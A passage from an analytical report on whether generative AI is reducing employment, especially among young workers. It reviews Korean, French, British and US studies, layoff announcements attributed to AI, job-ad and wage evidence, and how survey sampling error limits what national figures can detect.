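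The bank says South Korea's shrinking population may have contributed significantly to the change. A shortage of young people can reduce youth employment even if employers want to hire them. That alone would not put nearly all the losses in exposed sectors, but the 94% is less striking if a large share of young Koreans already worked in those sectors. Oh Sam-il, a researcher at the bank, thinks AI is accelerating a decline in career opportunities for the young, but does not claim it is the only cause.

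Unemployment among young Koreans fell despite the job losses. The average rate for those with university degrees fell from 8.2% in 2019–2022 to 7% afterwards. The rate for those with less education fell further, from 8% to 5.4%, so graduates did worse relative to other young people.

*Generative AI*, a Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published in October 2026, found weaker hiring in France without a clear loss of jobs overall. Since the end of 2022, hiring of young people on permanent contracts has fallen more in the occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Contract terminations have also declined. Total employment at firms that say they use AI intensively does not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

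Hires and terminations can both fall without changing the number of jobs. If a firm usually hires 100 people a year and loses 100, and both numbers drop to 80, its headcount stays the same, but young people trying to get in have a fifth fewer openings. The French pattern resembles the ADP data, in which separations fell as well as hiring. It would also fit an economy in which people stay in their jobs because they doubt they can find better ones. Enough firms already use AI for an effect to be possible. Genre and Parpais report that two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI in early 2026, based on a survey of some 7,000 firms.

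The British evidence is closer to the Stanford result, though the effect may be smaller. *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Klein Teeselink, 2025) compared more and less exposed firms and occupations in the United Kingdom from 2021 to 2025. Highly exposed firms reduced employment, mostly in junior positions. A typical difference in exposure (one standard deviation) was associated with about 0.4% fewer junior positions and a negligible change in senior ones. That effect is small, but it isn't directly comparable with the 19% gap, which is between groups of occupations at opposite ends of the exposure scale.

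British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* reports much larger figures for the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia together. The junior share of new hires in these countries has fallen 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. Entry-level hires are down by 14% to 29%, while senior hires are up by 5% to 21%. A similar change in four countries suggests a common cause rather than a national one, such as an American tax change. But AI, remote work and higher interest rates reached all four countries, and a comparison with 2019 combines their effects. Early-career employment also declined in Denmark, where the available evidence suggests that AI adoption was not the main reason.

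### How exposed jobs can shrink while unemployment stays flat

The studies of employment and unemployment are easier to reconcile than they look, because a graduate who doesn't get an AI-exposed job may not become unemployed. Suppose that of 1,000 recent graduates, 550 have exposed jobs, 377 have other jobs and 73 are unemployed, an unemployment rate of 7.3%. A few years later, employers offer the next 1,000 graduates 60 fewer exposed jobs. Of those who miss out, 30 take other jobs, 15 return to university and 15 stop looking for work, so the number unemployed is still 73.

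| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs | 550 | 490 |
| Other jobs | 377 | 407 |
| Unemployed | 73 | 73 |
| Studying or not looking | 0 | 30 |
| Unemployment rate | 7.3% | 7.5% |

Employment in AI-exposed jobs has fallen by 11% and employment in other jobs has grown by 8%, a relative gap of about 17%, while the unemployment rate has barely moved. A gap close to the Stanford figure is therefore compatible with Fairlie and Wu's finding, although the ADP data show little sign of so many graduates moving into less exposed jobs.

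The wider definition of unemployment would include those of the 15 who stopped looking but still want a job. It would miss the 15 who returned to university, because Fairlie and Wu leave out anyone enrolled. It would also miss the 30 who took other jobs, even if they earn much less than they expected.

The two studies also cover different people. Many of the young receptionists, bank tellers and customer service representatives in the ADP data have no degree, so their difficulties affect Fairlie and Wu's comparison group of young workers without degrees rather than the graduate unemployment rate. If AI reduced hiring of both junior accountants and young receptionists, unemployment could rise in both groups, and the difference between them would understate the effect. The graduate rate also includes nurses and teachers, whose jobs are only moderately exposed to AI, and steady demand for them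 would offset some of the losses among programmers and accountants.

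## Layoffs, hiring and pay

Some companies say they are cutting jobs because of AI, which seems to contradict the Yale finding of no mass displacement. Figures for these layoffs usually come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers hire to help dismissed workers find new jobs.

### Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

US employers attributed 20,992 announced job cuts to AI in November 2026, or 28% of the month's total, according to a report on the Challenger count by the Chinese financial site 中财网, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) ("AI layoffs up sixteenfold in November as restructuring spreads beyond tech"). From January to November they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, which was 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

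AI accounted for only about 5% of announced job cuts in 2025, and its share rose in 2026 partly because other cuts became rarer. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counts 692,510 announced cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, down 41% from a year earlier. More than half of that drop came from government, where cuts fell 92%. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share in 2026 would have been about 12%.

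The monthly figures are also erratic. Employers had attributed 112,713 job cuts to AI by the end of July, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). That leaves fewer than 9,000 for August through October, before the jump in November.

Much of that jump may come from a single company. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would use automation to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced 15,790. If most of these cuts are part of Procter & Gamble's plan, they will take about four years. Some of the automation may be factory machinery rather than the generative AI that the Yale team studied.

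Challenger adds up the job cuts that employers announce and sorts them by the reason each employer gives, which nobody verifies. The count leaves out unannounced layoffs, which are the majority. Official figures for all employers are far larger. Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026) gives total separations for October, and its *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026) gives layoffs for September.

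| Measure | Workers per month |
|---|---|
| All separations, including resignations (October 2026) | 5.2 million |
| Layoffs and discharges (September 2026) | 1.6 million |
| Announced job cuts (average, January to November 2026) | 63,000 |
| Announced job cuts attributed to AI (same average) | 12,900 |

Cuts attributed to AI therefore equal about 0.25% of monthly separations and 0.8% of layoffs. Even the unusually high November figure equals only 1.3% of layoffs.

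Since 2023, when Challenger began tracking AI as a reason for job cuts, employers have attributed 214,218 cuts to it, or about 0.13% of current employment. If every one of those workers moved from a shrinking occupation to a growing one, the dissimilarity index would rise by 0.13 percentage points, far too little for the Yale team to notice. The announcements could therefore all be truthful without contradicting the team's finding.

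Still, the count could miss a lot of displacement, because announced cuts equal only about 4% of layoffs. There is little reason to assume that AI caused the same 21% of all layoffs, which would be more than 300,000 a month. Companies that announce job cuts tend to be large and to want to impress shareholders, so their reasons are a poor guide to why small firms lay people off.

### Whether AI is the real reason

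Critics call it "AI-washing" when a company blames AI for cuts it would have made anyway. SIEPR cites Sam Altman of OpenAI as one such critic. Another is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who considers AI an excuse for companies to shed staff they never needed. Both men profit from AI and would prefer that people not blame it for unemployment, but labor economists without that interest are skeptical too. SIEPR's researchers think some companies are correcting pandemic over-hiring and others want to free up cash to invest in AI.

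The management scholar Peter Cappelli said in CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear* that some announcements of AI-related layoffs are spin, because investors like to hear that a company is using AI. He expects AI to replace workers slowly, since language models can do single tasks but not whole roles, and redesigning work around them is messy and expensive. Daniel Zhao, a labor economist, described companies that cut staff in one product area to pay for another where they plan to use more AI. He said such cuts have nothing to do with whether AI can do the dismissed workers' jobs.

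Cuts like those Zhao describes are a consequence of the AI boom, but they are not displacement as defined here, because AI doesn't take over the work. If a software company closes its games division to pay for data centers, the game designers lose their jobs even though AI isn't doing their work. The Yale tests would count them among the unemployed whatever the reason for their dismissal. Arguments about AI-washing therefore concern why companies lay people off, but they can't explain why the national figures look stable.

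AI probably did cause some of the layoffs attributed to it. SIEPR accepts that AI automation may explain some narrow layoffs. Human resources executives see its effects more when companies combine roles or decide not to fill positions, and counts of job cuts include neither.

The November announcements are also harder to explain as a correction after the technology industry's hiring boom. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said the companies citing AI now included insurers and makers of consumer products, which were linking it to long-term plans for how they work, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, more than in any other month on record, including during the 2008 financial crisis. One of them, Allstate, has an AI efficiency program and plans to cut staff. Much of an insurer's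 work is reading documents and applying written rules to them, which language models can do.

Human Resources Director usefully suggests asking whether the company can name the work that AI will change. If an insurer says software will process simple claims, outsiders can later check whether it employs fewer claims handlers and still pays as many claims. A company that mentions only "efficiency" may just be cutting costs.

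### What employers and workers report

Surveys reach the many employers that never announce a layoff, and most of them report no effect of AI on employment. In the Census Bureau data, 5% of firms report an effect, evenly split between gains and losses. The survey counts every firm equally, so the numbers of jobs gained and lost may still differ. A ten-person startup that hires one engineer because of AI would cancel out an insurer that eliminates 500 positions. The Atlanta Fed survey, in which 80% of executives saw no change in headcount or productivity, is also hard to convert into jobs. The other 20% may include executives who saw higher productivity but no change in headcount, and others whose companies hired more people.

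*AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026) cites New York Fed surveys from 2025 in which very few firms in the region had laid anyone off because of AI, but more expected to do so or to hire less. In May 2026, Liberty Street Economics reported that many more firms in the region were retraining workers in exposed occupations than were reducing hiring in those occupations. Firms that retrain their staff may also choose not to replace people who leave, which would mean fewer openings for beginners.

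In Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon describes a survey of 1,250 employed adults that the market research company YouGov ran for him between 30 July and 4 August 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. About 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% said they had received a promotion they connected with it. Dixon, who calls himself an AI pessimist, was surprised that so few reported losing a job.

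Three percent of workers would be about 4.9 million people, more than 20 times the job cuts that employers have attributed to AI since 2023. The margin of error is about 1 percentage point, so chance can't explain the difference. Part of it must come from unannounced layoffs. Another part probably comes from mistaken answers, because dismissed workers often don't know why their employer chose them. If 1% of workers had actually lost a job to AI and 2% of the others wrongly said they had, the poll would still show 3%.

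The sample excluded anyone without a job, so it missed people who had lost work to AI and were still looking. This probably doesn't change the overall figure much. Even if one in five of the 7.1 million unemployed had lost a job to AI, the share of the whole labor force that had done so would rise only to about 3.7%. But the exclusion biases the comparison between losses and gains, because everyone who had found and kept an AI-related job was eligible for the poll, while many people who had lost a job to AI were not. YouGov's respondents also volunteer for its online panel and may differ from other workers in ways that weighting doesn't correct.

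Dixon's question about lost jobs also misses people firms never hired, who matter most for the Stanford gap. A graduate who works in a café after failing to find a junior accounting job would truthfully answer no. An employer might not report that it hired one fewer graduate either, especially if it never opened the position.

### Job ads

Job ads can show a fall in demand for workers before anyone is hired or dismissed. Liu and Webber, economists at the Federal Reserve, used Lightcast's database of online ads from September 2023 to November 2025 to test whether companies that adopt AI post fewer ads. They measured adoption by the share of businesses in each industry that told the Census Bureau they used AI or planned to, and separately by the share of a firm's own earlier ads that asked for experience with AI or machine learning.

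They found no sign that AI adoption reduces hiring. In the comparison of more than a million firms, those that had asked for AI skills posted slightly more jobs one to six months later, and no more or fewer after a year. The short-term increase is tiny. The one-month coefficient of 0.082 means that a firm whose ads all asked for AI skills would post about 8% more jobs than one whose ads never did. Only 1.6% of the average firm's ads mention such skills, so the implied increase is

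$$0.082 \times 0.016 \approx 0.0013,$$

or about 0.13%. Liu and Webber doubt that AI caused even this, since thriving firms are more likely to invest in it.

The comparison by industry is less precise. When an industry's AI adoption was 10 percentage points higher, its firms posted an estimated 0.3% fewer jobs six months later, but the margin of error was nearly 4 points, so the test could have missed a loss of a few percent. The firm-level test is precise, but it identifies adopters by their demand for specialists, so it misses companies whose existing staff started using chatbots.

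SIEPR cites a similar result from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses. Employment at its customers grew 10% in the two years after they adopted AI, mainly at those that spent the most on it per employee. Ramp's customers are disproportionately technology firms, and companies that are already growing have more money to spend on AI.

Liu and Webber counted all of a firm's job ads together. They note that this could hide a large loss in some occupations if firms shifted their hiring to others. For example, a bank that replaced ten ads for junior analysts with ten for experienced engineers would show no change in its total. Hosseini and Lichtinger's results suggest that firms that adopted AI have made shifts of this kind.

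Dallas Fed economists Dodini and Smith found that job ads in Texas fell more for occupations that AI can automate more. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* compares occupations within the same industry, using records of what people do with Claude to measure how automatable each one is. For every 10-percentage-point difference in the share of tasks that AI can automate, ads had fallen by an extra 5% by the end of 2023 and about 8% by early 2025. For example, nearly 5% of a medical records technician's tasks are automatable, so by early 2025 ads for technicians would have fallen by about 4% relative to ads for a job with no automatable tasks. Results for the whole country were similar.

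They estimate that AI reduced the total number of job ads in Texas by 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025. These totals are less reliable than the comparison between occupations. If a firm moves an ad from an exposed occupation to an unexposed one, the difference between the two grows but the total stays the same.

The timing is disputed as well. Liberty Street Economics used similar exposure scores from Anthropic with ads from the same database, and found that exposed occupations began to fall behind before 2022. It found no clear further break after ChatGPT's release, and the gap stopped growing after 2023. Dodini and Smith compared jobs within the same industry, which removes the effect of a slump in technology or finance, and the gap they measured kept growing into 2025. Their comparison is better for identifying AI's effect, but some of the 8% could still come from a decline that started without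 AI.

Employers have also changed what they ask for in exposed jobs. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) used a language model to identify the tasks in 9.4 million US job ads and judge which of them AI could speed up. The average exposure of advertised jobs fell from the third quarter of 2023 to mid-2025. Shifts between jobs, such as a consultancy posting fewer ads for analysts, accounted for 52% of the decline. Changes to the tasks within jobs, such as asking analysts to spend more time with clients and less time writing summaries, accounted for 39%. The rest came from both happening together.

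Shifts in hiring explained about 71% of the decline among senior jobs, and they began earlier there than among junior jobs. This doesn't fit a simple account in which AI removes only beginners' jobs. But average exposure started to fall in 2022, so these changes have the same timing problem as the decline in ads. Employers can also rewrite an ad without changing the job.

Ads for software developers have partly recovered, even though programming is among the jobs most exposed to AI. They rose by nearly 15% between February 2025 and mid-2026 while all US job ads fell by 7%, according to 中财网's *AI工具后软件开发岗位反弹 招聘增近15%* (2026) ("Software development jobs rebound after AI tools"), which summarizes an analysis by Indeed. The rebound began around the time Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software largely on its own. Such tools may have led companies to order more software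 by making it cheaper to produce. If they had simply replaced programmers, one would expect fewer ads. Developer ads were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level.

Beginners have benefited less from the rebound in developer ads. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that senior roles accounted for 71% of the net increase between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37% (some ads belong to both groups). More than 47% of developer ads mentioned AI in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). A 23-year-old programmer could therefore have as much trouble finding work as before.

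The rebound may also have slowed. In November, the newsletter report *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) found that demand for engineers had stalled, based on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies.

Demand for workers has risen in other exposed fields. Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that 4.6% of all US jobs were open in October 2026, the highest rate since May 2024, and that finance and professional services led the increase. Hiring and layoff rates did not change, so the openings had not yet turned into more jobs. Ryan Nunn, the Yale Budget Lab's director of research, told CFO Brew that hiring in finance and insurance had weakened a little as those industries adopted AI, but that hiring had also weakened across the economy.

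### Pay

Employers can also respond to AI by paying less instead of employing fewer people. The main evidence comes from Edlich and Slok of the investment firm Apollo, who estimated a 6.7% decline in real wage growth, with no detectable job losses, in occupations with heavy AI use. They used difference-in-differences on 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, counting an occupation's AI use as heavy if it scored at least 0.5 on an exposure measure based on Claude conversations.

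They appear to mean that pay is 6.7% lower than it would have been, although their wording is unclear. They estimate a loss of $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, which is 6.7% of a salary of about $72,000. If they instead meant a 6.7% decline in real wage growth, growth of 1.5% a year would fall only to 1.4%, which hardly anyone would notice.

A loss that large should be visible in other data, and the breakdown by type of worker makes the estimate harder to believe. Edlich and Slok report a decline of 24.3% for service workers and 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, but no significant effect for top earners. Few service occupations use AI heavily, so the 24.3% figure probably depends on a handful of them. Edlich and Slok conclude that firms are keeping AI's productivity gains by holding down pay. Lower pay alone isn't enough to show this, because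 weaker demand for those workers could also cause it.

Academic studies mostly don't support the Apollo estimate. Liu and Webber cite work by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues, who found significant wage gains in AI-exposed occupations, the opposite of Apollo's result, and little or no effect on the number of jobs. The Danish studies found no effect on earnings, and in the ADP records, base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations at every age.

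A change in who works in an occupation could explain some of the wage gains. Suppose a firm employs eight experienced accountants at $100,000 and two beginners at $60,000, for an average of $92,000. If the two beginners leave and the firm doesn't replace them, average pay rises to $100,000 although nobody has had a raise. This effect can't explain Apollo's result, because it would push average pay up, not down.

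The academic evidence for lower pay is strongest among people just entering the labor market. *Graduating into Disruption* found that initial earnings fell by 13% for graduates of exposed majors. Some of that loss came from graduates going into lower-paying sectors, so comparing wages within exposed occupations would not fully capture it.

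## How large an effect the national figures could miss

The Stanford figures make it possible to calculate how little a severe loss among young workers would change the national totals.

### The gap as a share of all workers

In November 2022, workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard sample, and 66% of workers of all ages were in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI. If young workers had the same mix of occupations as everyone else, about 4.9 of every 100 workers would have been both young and in an exposed occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the share of young workers who were in those two groups at about 57%, which lowers the figure to 4.2.

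With an 11% fall in this group and 10% growth among other young workers, the shortfall is 21% of the group's original size. As a share of all workers, it is

$$0.074 \times 0.57 \times 0.21 \approx 0.009,$$

or about 0.9 jobs for every 100 workers (1.0 with the 66% share). Total employment in the Stanford sample grew by about 6% over the same period, so without the shortfall it would have grown by about 7%. Someone who saw only the total would have no reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

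The Yale team's dissimilarity index would hardly move either. If all the missing workers were out of work, the exposed groups' share of employment would drop from 66% to 65.7%. That would add about 0.3 points to the index if the losses were spread evenly across exposed occupations. If instead every young person who missed out on an exposed job took a less exposed one, the same employment figures would mean that about 0.4 of every 100 workers had ended up in a different kind of job, which would add 0.4 points. Both numbers are well below the one-point difference between the ChatGPT and internet periods, which the Yale team considered small, so the two results can both be true.

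The figure of 0.9 jobs depends on some generous assumptions:

- **The sample matches the country.** It has too many exposed occupations, and the gap in the American Community Survey was only a sixth to a third as large as ADP's. Scaled down in that proportion, the shortfall would be 0.15 to 0.3 jobs per 100 workers. At current employment that is roughly 250,000 to 500,000 jobs, compared with nearly 1.5 million for the full 0.9.
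- **AI caused the whole gap.** Adjusting for education roughly halves the gap between the most and least exposed occupations, so AI's part could be much smaller.
- **Nobody found other work.** Graduates who took less exposed jobs count here as lost employment.

These assumptions all push the figure up, but the true effect could still be larger, because the figure leaves out workers over 25 and any harm that AI did to young people in the comparison group.

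### Sampling error in the household survey

The CPS estimates national figures from a sample of households, and a different sample in the same month would have given slightly different figures. The standard error measures how much an estimate varies by chance from one sample to another. A 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) guide *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (2018). If the interval around a change includes zero, the change is not statistically significant at that level.

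The unemployment rate has to move by about 0.21 percentage points in a month to pass this test. It did so only twice between January 2024 and March 2026, according to BLS's *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference in the unemployment rate*. For changes over 12 months, the thresholds in BLS's *Statistical summary table* (2025) are 0.28 points for the unemployment rate and 1.13 million people for total employment, about 0.7% of employed people.

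The survey would barely have detected a loss of nearly 1.5 million jobs in a single year if nothing else had changed, and it would have missed a loss of 250,000 to 500,000. The actual shortfall is even harder to detect because it built up over 43 months while employment was growing for other reasons.

The unemployment rate is a more sensitive test. If all 1.5 million had become unemployed, the rate would be almost 0.9 points higher. People would notice that increase, although they might blame a weak economy. The smaller estimates would raise the rate by 0.15 to 0.3 points, which is at or below the 12-month threshold. The increase would be even smaller if some of those people did not look for work.

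Sampling error grows quickly as the group gets narrower. If $n$ people in a group answer the survey each month, and the two months being compared are independent random samples, the smallest significant change in the group's size is roughly

$$1.645 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

Each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, according to BLS's *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026). The approximate group sizes in the table come from applying the Stanford sample's proportions to national employment, except for software developers, for whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted between 23 and 48 respondents a month. The threshold for all workers is the official one.

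| Group | Respondents per month | Smallest significant change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 47,000 | 0.7% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed groups | 2,000 | 5% |
| Aged 22–25, least exposed fifth | 220 | 16% |
| Software developers aged 22–25 | 36 | 39% |

Employment of young software developers would have to fall by more than a third before the survey could distinguish the drop from chance. The survey would detect a real drop exactly at that threshold only about half the time. The drop would have to be about one and a half times as large to be detected four times out of five.

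The broader groups are more informative. By the same calculation, the CPS could detect a difference of about 8 percentage points between young workers in the two most exposed groups and other young workers. A national gap as wide as ADP's 21 points should be visible in the CPS, but the 3 to 7 points that the American Community Survey suggests would not be. If only the most and least exposed fifths were compared, the difference would have to be about 17 points to be detectable, because so few young respondents work in the least exposed jobs. That is almost the size of the gap in the ADP data, which helps explain why the Stanford team got no clear answer from the CPS.

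Averaging several months reduces the error, but by less than if each month's sample were independent, because the survey interviews the same households repeatedly. In the BLS guide's worked example on Black employment, a three-month average has a standard error only 14% smaller than a single month's. Three independent samples would have reduced it by 42%.

### Fewer answers from a growing population

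The survey has also become less precise. Its sample of 60,000 eligible households is the same size as in 1981, although the population it represents has grown by 61%. The response rate fell from 90% in 2013 to 82% by February 2020, according to the Atlanta Fed's *More than missing data* (2026). It was 64% in November 2025, just after a government shutdown, according to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?* Each respondent therefore represents more people than twenty years ago, when the figure was about 2,100. A net change of fewer than 50 answers can now move the national unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points, according to the BLS report to Congress.

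The headline figures are still sound. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the BLS met its precision goals for the jobs report from 2020 to 2025, although the BLS relaxed one of those goals during the pandemic. GAO also warned that falling response rates put quality at risk. They do more harm to estimates for small groups, which had few respondents to begin with.

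Standard errors also don't account for some kinds of error. If unemployed graduates are less likely than employed ones to answer the survey, and the weighting doesn't correct for it, the survey will understate graduate unemployment however many households it contacts. Revised population estimates affect the CPS as well as the American Community Survey. Between March 2025 and March 2026, the share of adults in the labor force appeared to fall by 0.62 percentage points, but BLS attributes 0.4 points of that to new population figures. The remaining 0.22-point fall was not statistically significant.

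### A kitchen fire and a burning house

In their article for Brookings, the Yale researchers compared what their method might miss to a small stove fire, and what it would clearly detect to a burning house. In this report's terms, the stove fire is a shortfall of somewhere between 0.15 and 0.9 jobs per 100 workers. A burning house would be something like the loss of about 10 jobs per 100 workers in Massenkoff and McCrory's scenario, where everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce loses their job.

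The comparison is less helpful for effects in between. If AI eliminated two or three jobs per 100 over several years, unemployment would probably rise noticeably, but a mild recession could raise it just as much. The Yale tests by exposure group could help distinguish these two causes.

A test of hiring can detect a smaller effect in the same survey. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic followed CPS respondents from month to month and counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job. About 2% a month started jobs in the least exposed occupations, and that rate stayed steady. The rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point from 2024. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, it was 14% lower than in 2022, with no such drop among workers over 25.

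This matches the pattern in the ADP data and comes from an independent source. However, the result is barely significant, and surveys often record job changes inaccurately. Some of the young people who did not start exposed jobs may have stayed in the jobs they already had.

### Slow adoption and fast progress

Even if accurate, the finding of no mass displacement covers only the first few years of AI use. Companies bought large numbers of personal computers in the 1980s, yet in 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. SIEPR explains that firms first had to buy business software, retrain their staff and reorganize, and that measurable gains came only in the late 1990s. If AI follows the same course, one would expect stable employment figures in 2025 and 2026 whether or not large changes come later.

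Estimates of the share of firms using AI range from about 20% to more than 80%, mainly because they count different things. In mid-2026, SIEPR put the share of firms using AI at about 20% in Census Bureau data and the share of workers using it on the job at over 40%. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) reports more recent Census figures, which put the share of businesses at a quarter. A survey of executives gives more than 80%, but it weights each firm by its number of employees. If one company with 900 employees uses AI and nine companies with 10 employees each do not, only 10% of the firms use AI, but that 10% employs 91% of the workers.

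The trend in the Census figures is also hard to interpret. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services. Since then it has asked about any use of AI, and part of the apparent growth comes from this broader question.

Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. SIEPR describes most companies as still experimenting with AI, using it only occasionally or in one or two parts of the business. Firms eventually made computers productive by reorganizing around them, but few have done this with AI, so most of its effect on employment may still be to come.

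The main objection to the comparison with computers is that AI is improving much faster. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. The tasks are mostly in software. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

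The data in the original Yale study end five months after models reached the one-hour mark. The study therefore mostly describes how employers responded to AI that could answer questions and draft text but could seldom complete several hours of work on its own. Kolko warned in a review for Brookings that even robust conclusions about one generation of models could quickly become obsolete.

Whether faster progress means faster displacement depends on what is holding employers back. A hospital worried about liability and patient privacy won't necessarily move sooner because a model can work for 27 hours instead of one. But some firms have kept their junior staff because AI could do only parts of the job, and better models remove that obstacle. Upgrades are also easier than they were with computers, because a company that has connected its software to an AI model can often switch to a better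 one without new equipment. The second stage of adoption could therefore be much quicker than the first.

Models improved enormously between August 2025 and the October 2026 update, yet the Yale lab still found no connection between AI and employment. This is evidence against the idea that displacement happens soon after models become more capable, but it is less informative about whether displacement happens after a delay of two or three years.

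### From "not yet" to "not soon"

Some readers take the Yale finding as a sign that mass displacement is unlikely soon. The strength of that evidence depends on what people who expect rapid displacement would have predicted for the same period.

Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to transform employment quickly, within about five years, or slowly, over decades. If calm figures through August 2025 had a 99% chance under slow change and a 90% chance under fast change, seeing them should lower that person's belief in fast change only from 50% to about 48%. If the chance under fast change had been just 50%, that belief should fall to about 34%.

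Most versions of the fast view resemble the first case. Amodei's forecast runs until 2030, and SIEPR describes others who expect world-altering effects "as early as 2027". The original Yale data are strong evidence that mass displacement had not happened by 2025, but they barely test these forecasts. Stable figures at the end of 2026 are somewhat stronger evidence against them, and stable figures in 2028 would be much stronger.

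The Yale researchers do not make the inference. They added "for now" to the title of their Brookings article, wrote that the picture "could change at any point", and said it was too soon to know how much disruption AI would cause or how quickly. Their closest remark to a forecast is that AI's path so far looks more like that of a "normal technology" than like the rapid takeoff that the AI 2027 project predicted. The phrase comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect gradual change. The researchers also say that effects on narrow groups of workers might be early signs of wider disruption.

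It is equally unsafe to conclude that the gap among young workers must spread to everyone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make no predictions about whether the trends will continue. The gap was still widening in mid-2026, but young workers in exposed occupations have been losing ground at a fairly steady pace since mid-2020. If better models were rapidly making displacement worse, that pace would probably have increased.

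Still, a steady reduction in hiring would eventually show up in the national figures even if it never got worse. Each year of age between 22 and 25 accounts for about 1.85% of the workers in the Stanford sample. If 57% of each new group would have worked in exposed occupations, and a 21% shortfall followed them as they got older, the total shortfall would grow by about 0.2 jobs per 100 workers every year, from 0.9 in 2026 to about 2 in 2031. This assumes that people who miss out on a first job never catch up, which is probably too pessimistic. Employment among workers in their late twenties will give the first evidence of whether they do.

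The Stanford lab also looks for signs beyond employment. Its June 2026 research note tracks 12 indicators of explosive, AI-driven economic growth, such as productivity and the share of income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of such growth, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of those two is capital's share of income, but it was already rising long before ChatGPT, so its rise is weak evidence about AI.

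### Data that would narrow the range

According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the ideal data would cover every worker in the country, arrive frequently, and record age and occupation. No existing source meets all these requirements. The CPS is too small, the American Community Survey arrives too late, and the government's administrative records leave out occupations. Adding job titles to the wage records that employers already file would probably help most in settling whether the ADP gap exists nationally, because it would show whether young accountants missing from the payrolls of ADP's clients had found work at other firms.

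The CPS itself may improve. The BLS plans to let households answer online, after testing the new method on a parallel sample for about 18 months. The test matters because people may answer questions about their job search differently online, which could shift the unemployment rate even if the economy hasn't changed. The plan would cost about $60 million a year.

The BLS would then add the test households to the main survey. With 40,000 more eligible households and similar response rates, sampling error would fall by about 23%. The smallest detectable change for young software developers would drop from 39% to about 30%. That gain is modest, but the larger sample would help with broader groups, such as all young workers in exposed jobs. The BLS also sees an opportunity to use a redesigned survey to identify how AI is affecting the labor force. Questions about AI use at work would be especially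 valuable because they would link each person's AI use to their occupation and employment.

The Yale researchers want usage data from all the major AI companies, covering both individuals and businesses. Anthropic publishes detailed figures and OpenAI has published summaries. The researchers ask Google, Microsoft and others to share data too, which would make measures of AI use depend less on one company's customers.

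Usage data alone can't show whether a company that automated its invoices employs fewer clerks. To find out, researchers would need to match each firm's AI use to its payroll, which ADP's anonymized records don't allow. A secure match, perhaps inside a statistical agency, would show whether firms hired fewer young people after they began automating work, and in which jobs. Firms choose when to adopt AI, which would complicate the analysis, but researchers could compare firms that adopted the same tools at different times and check whether hiring fell before or after adoption.
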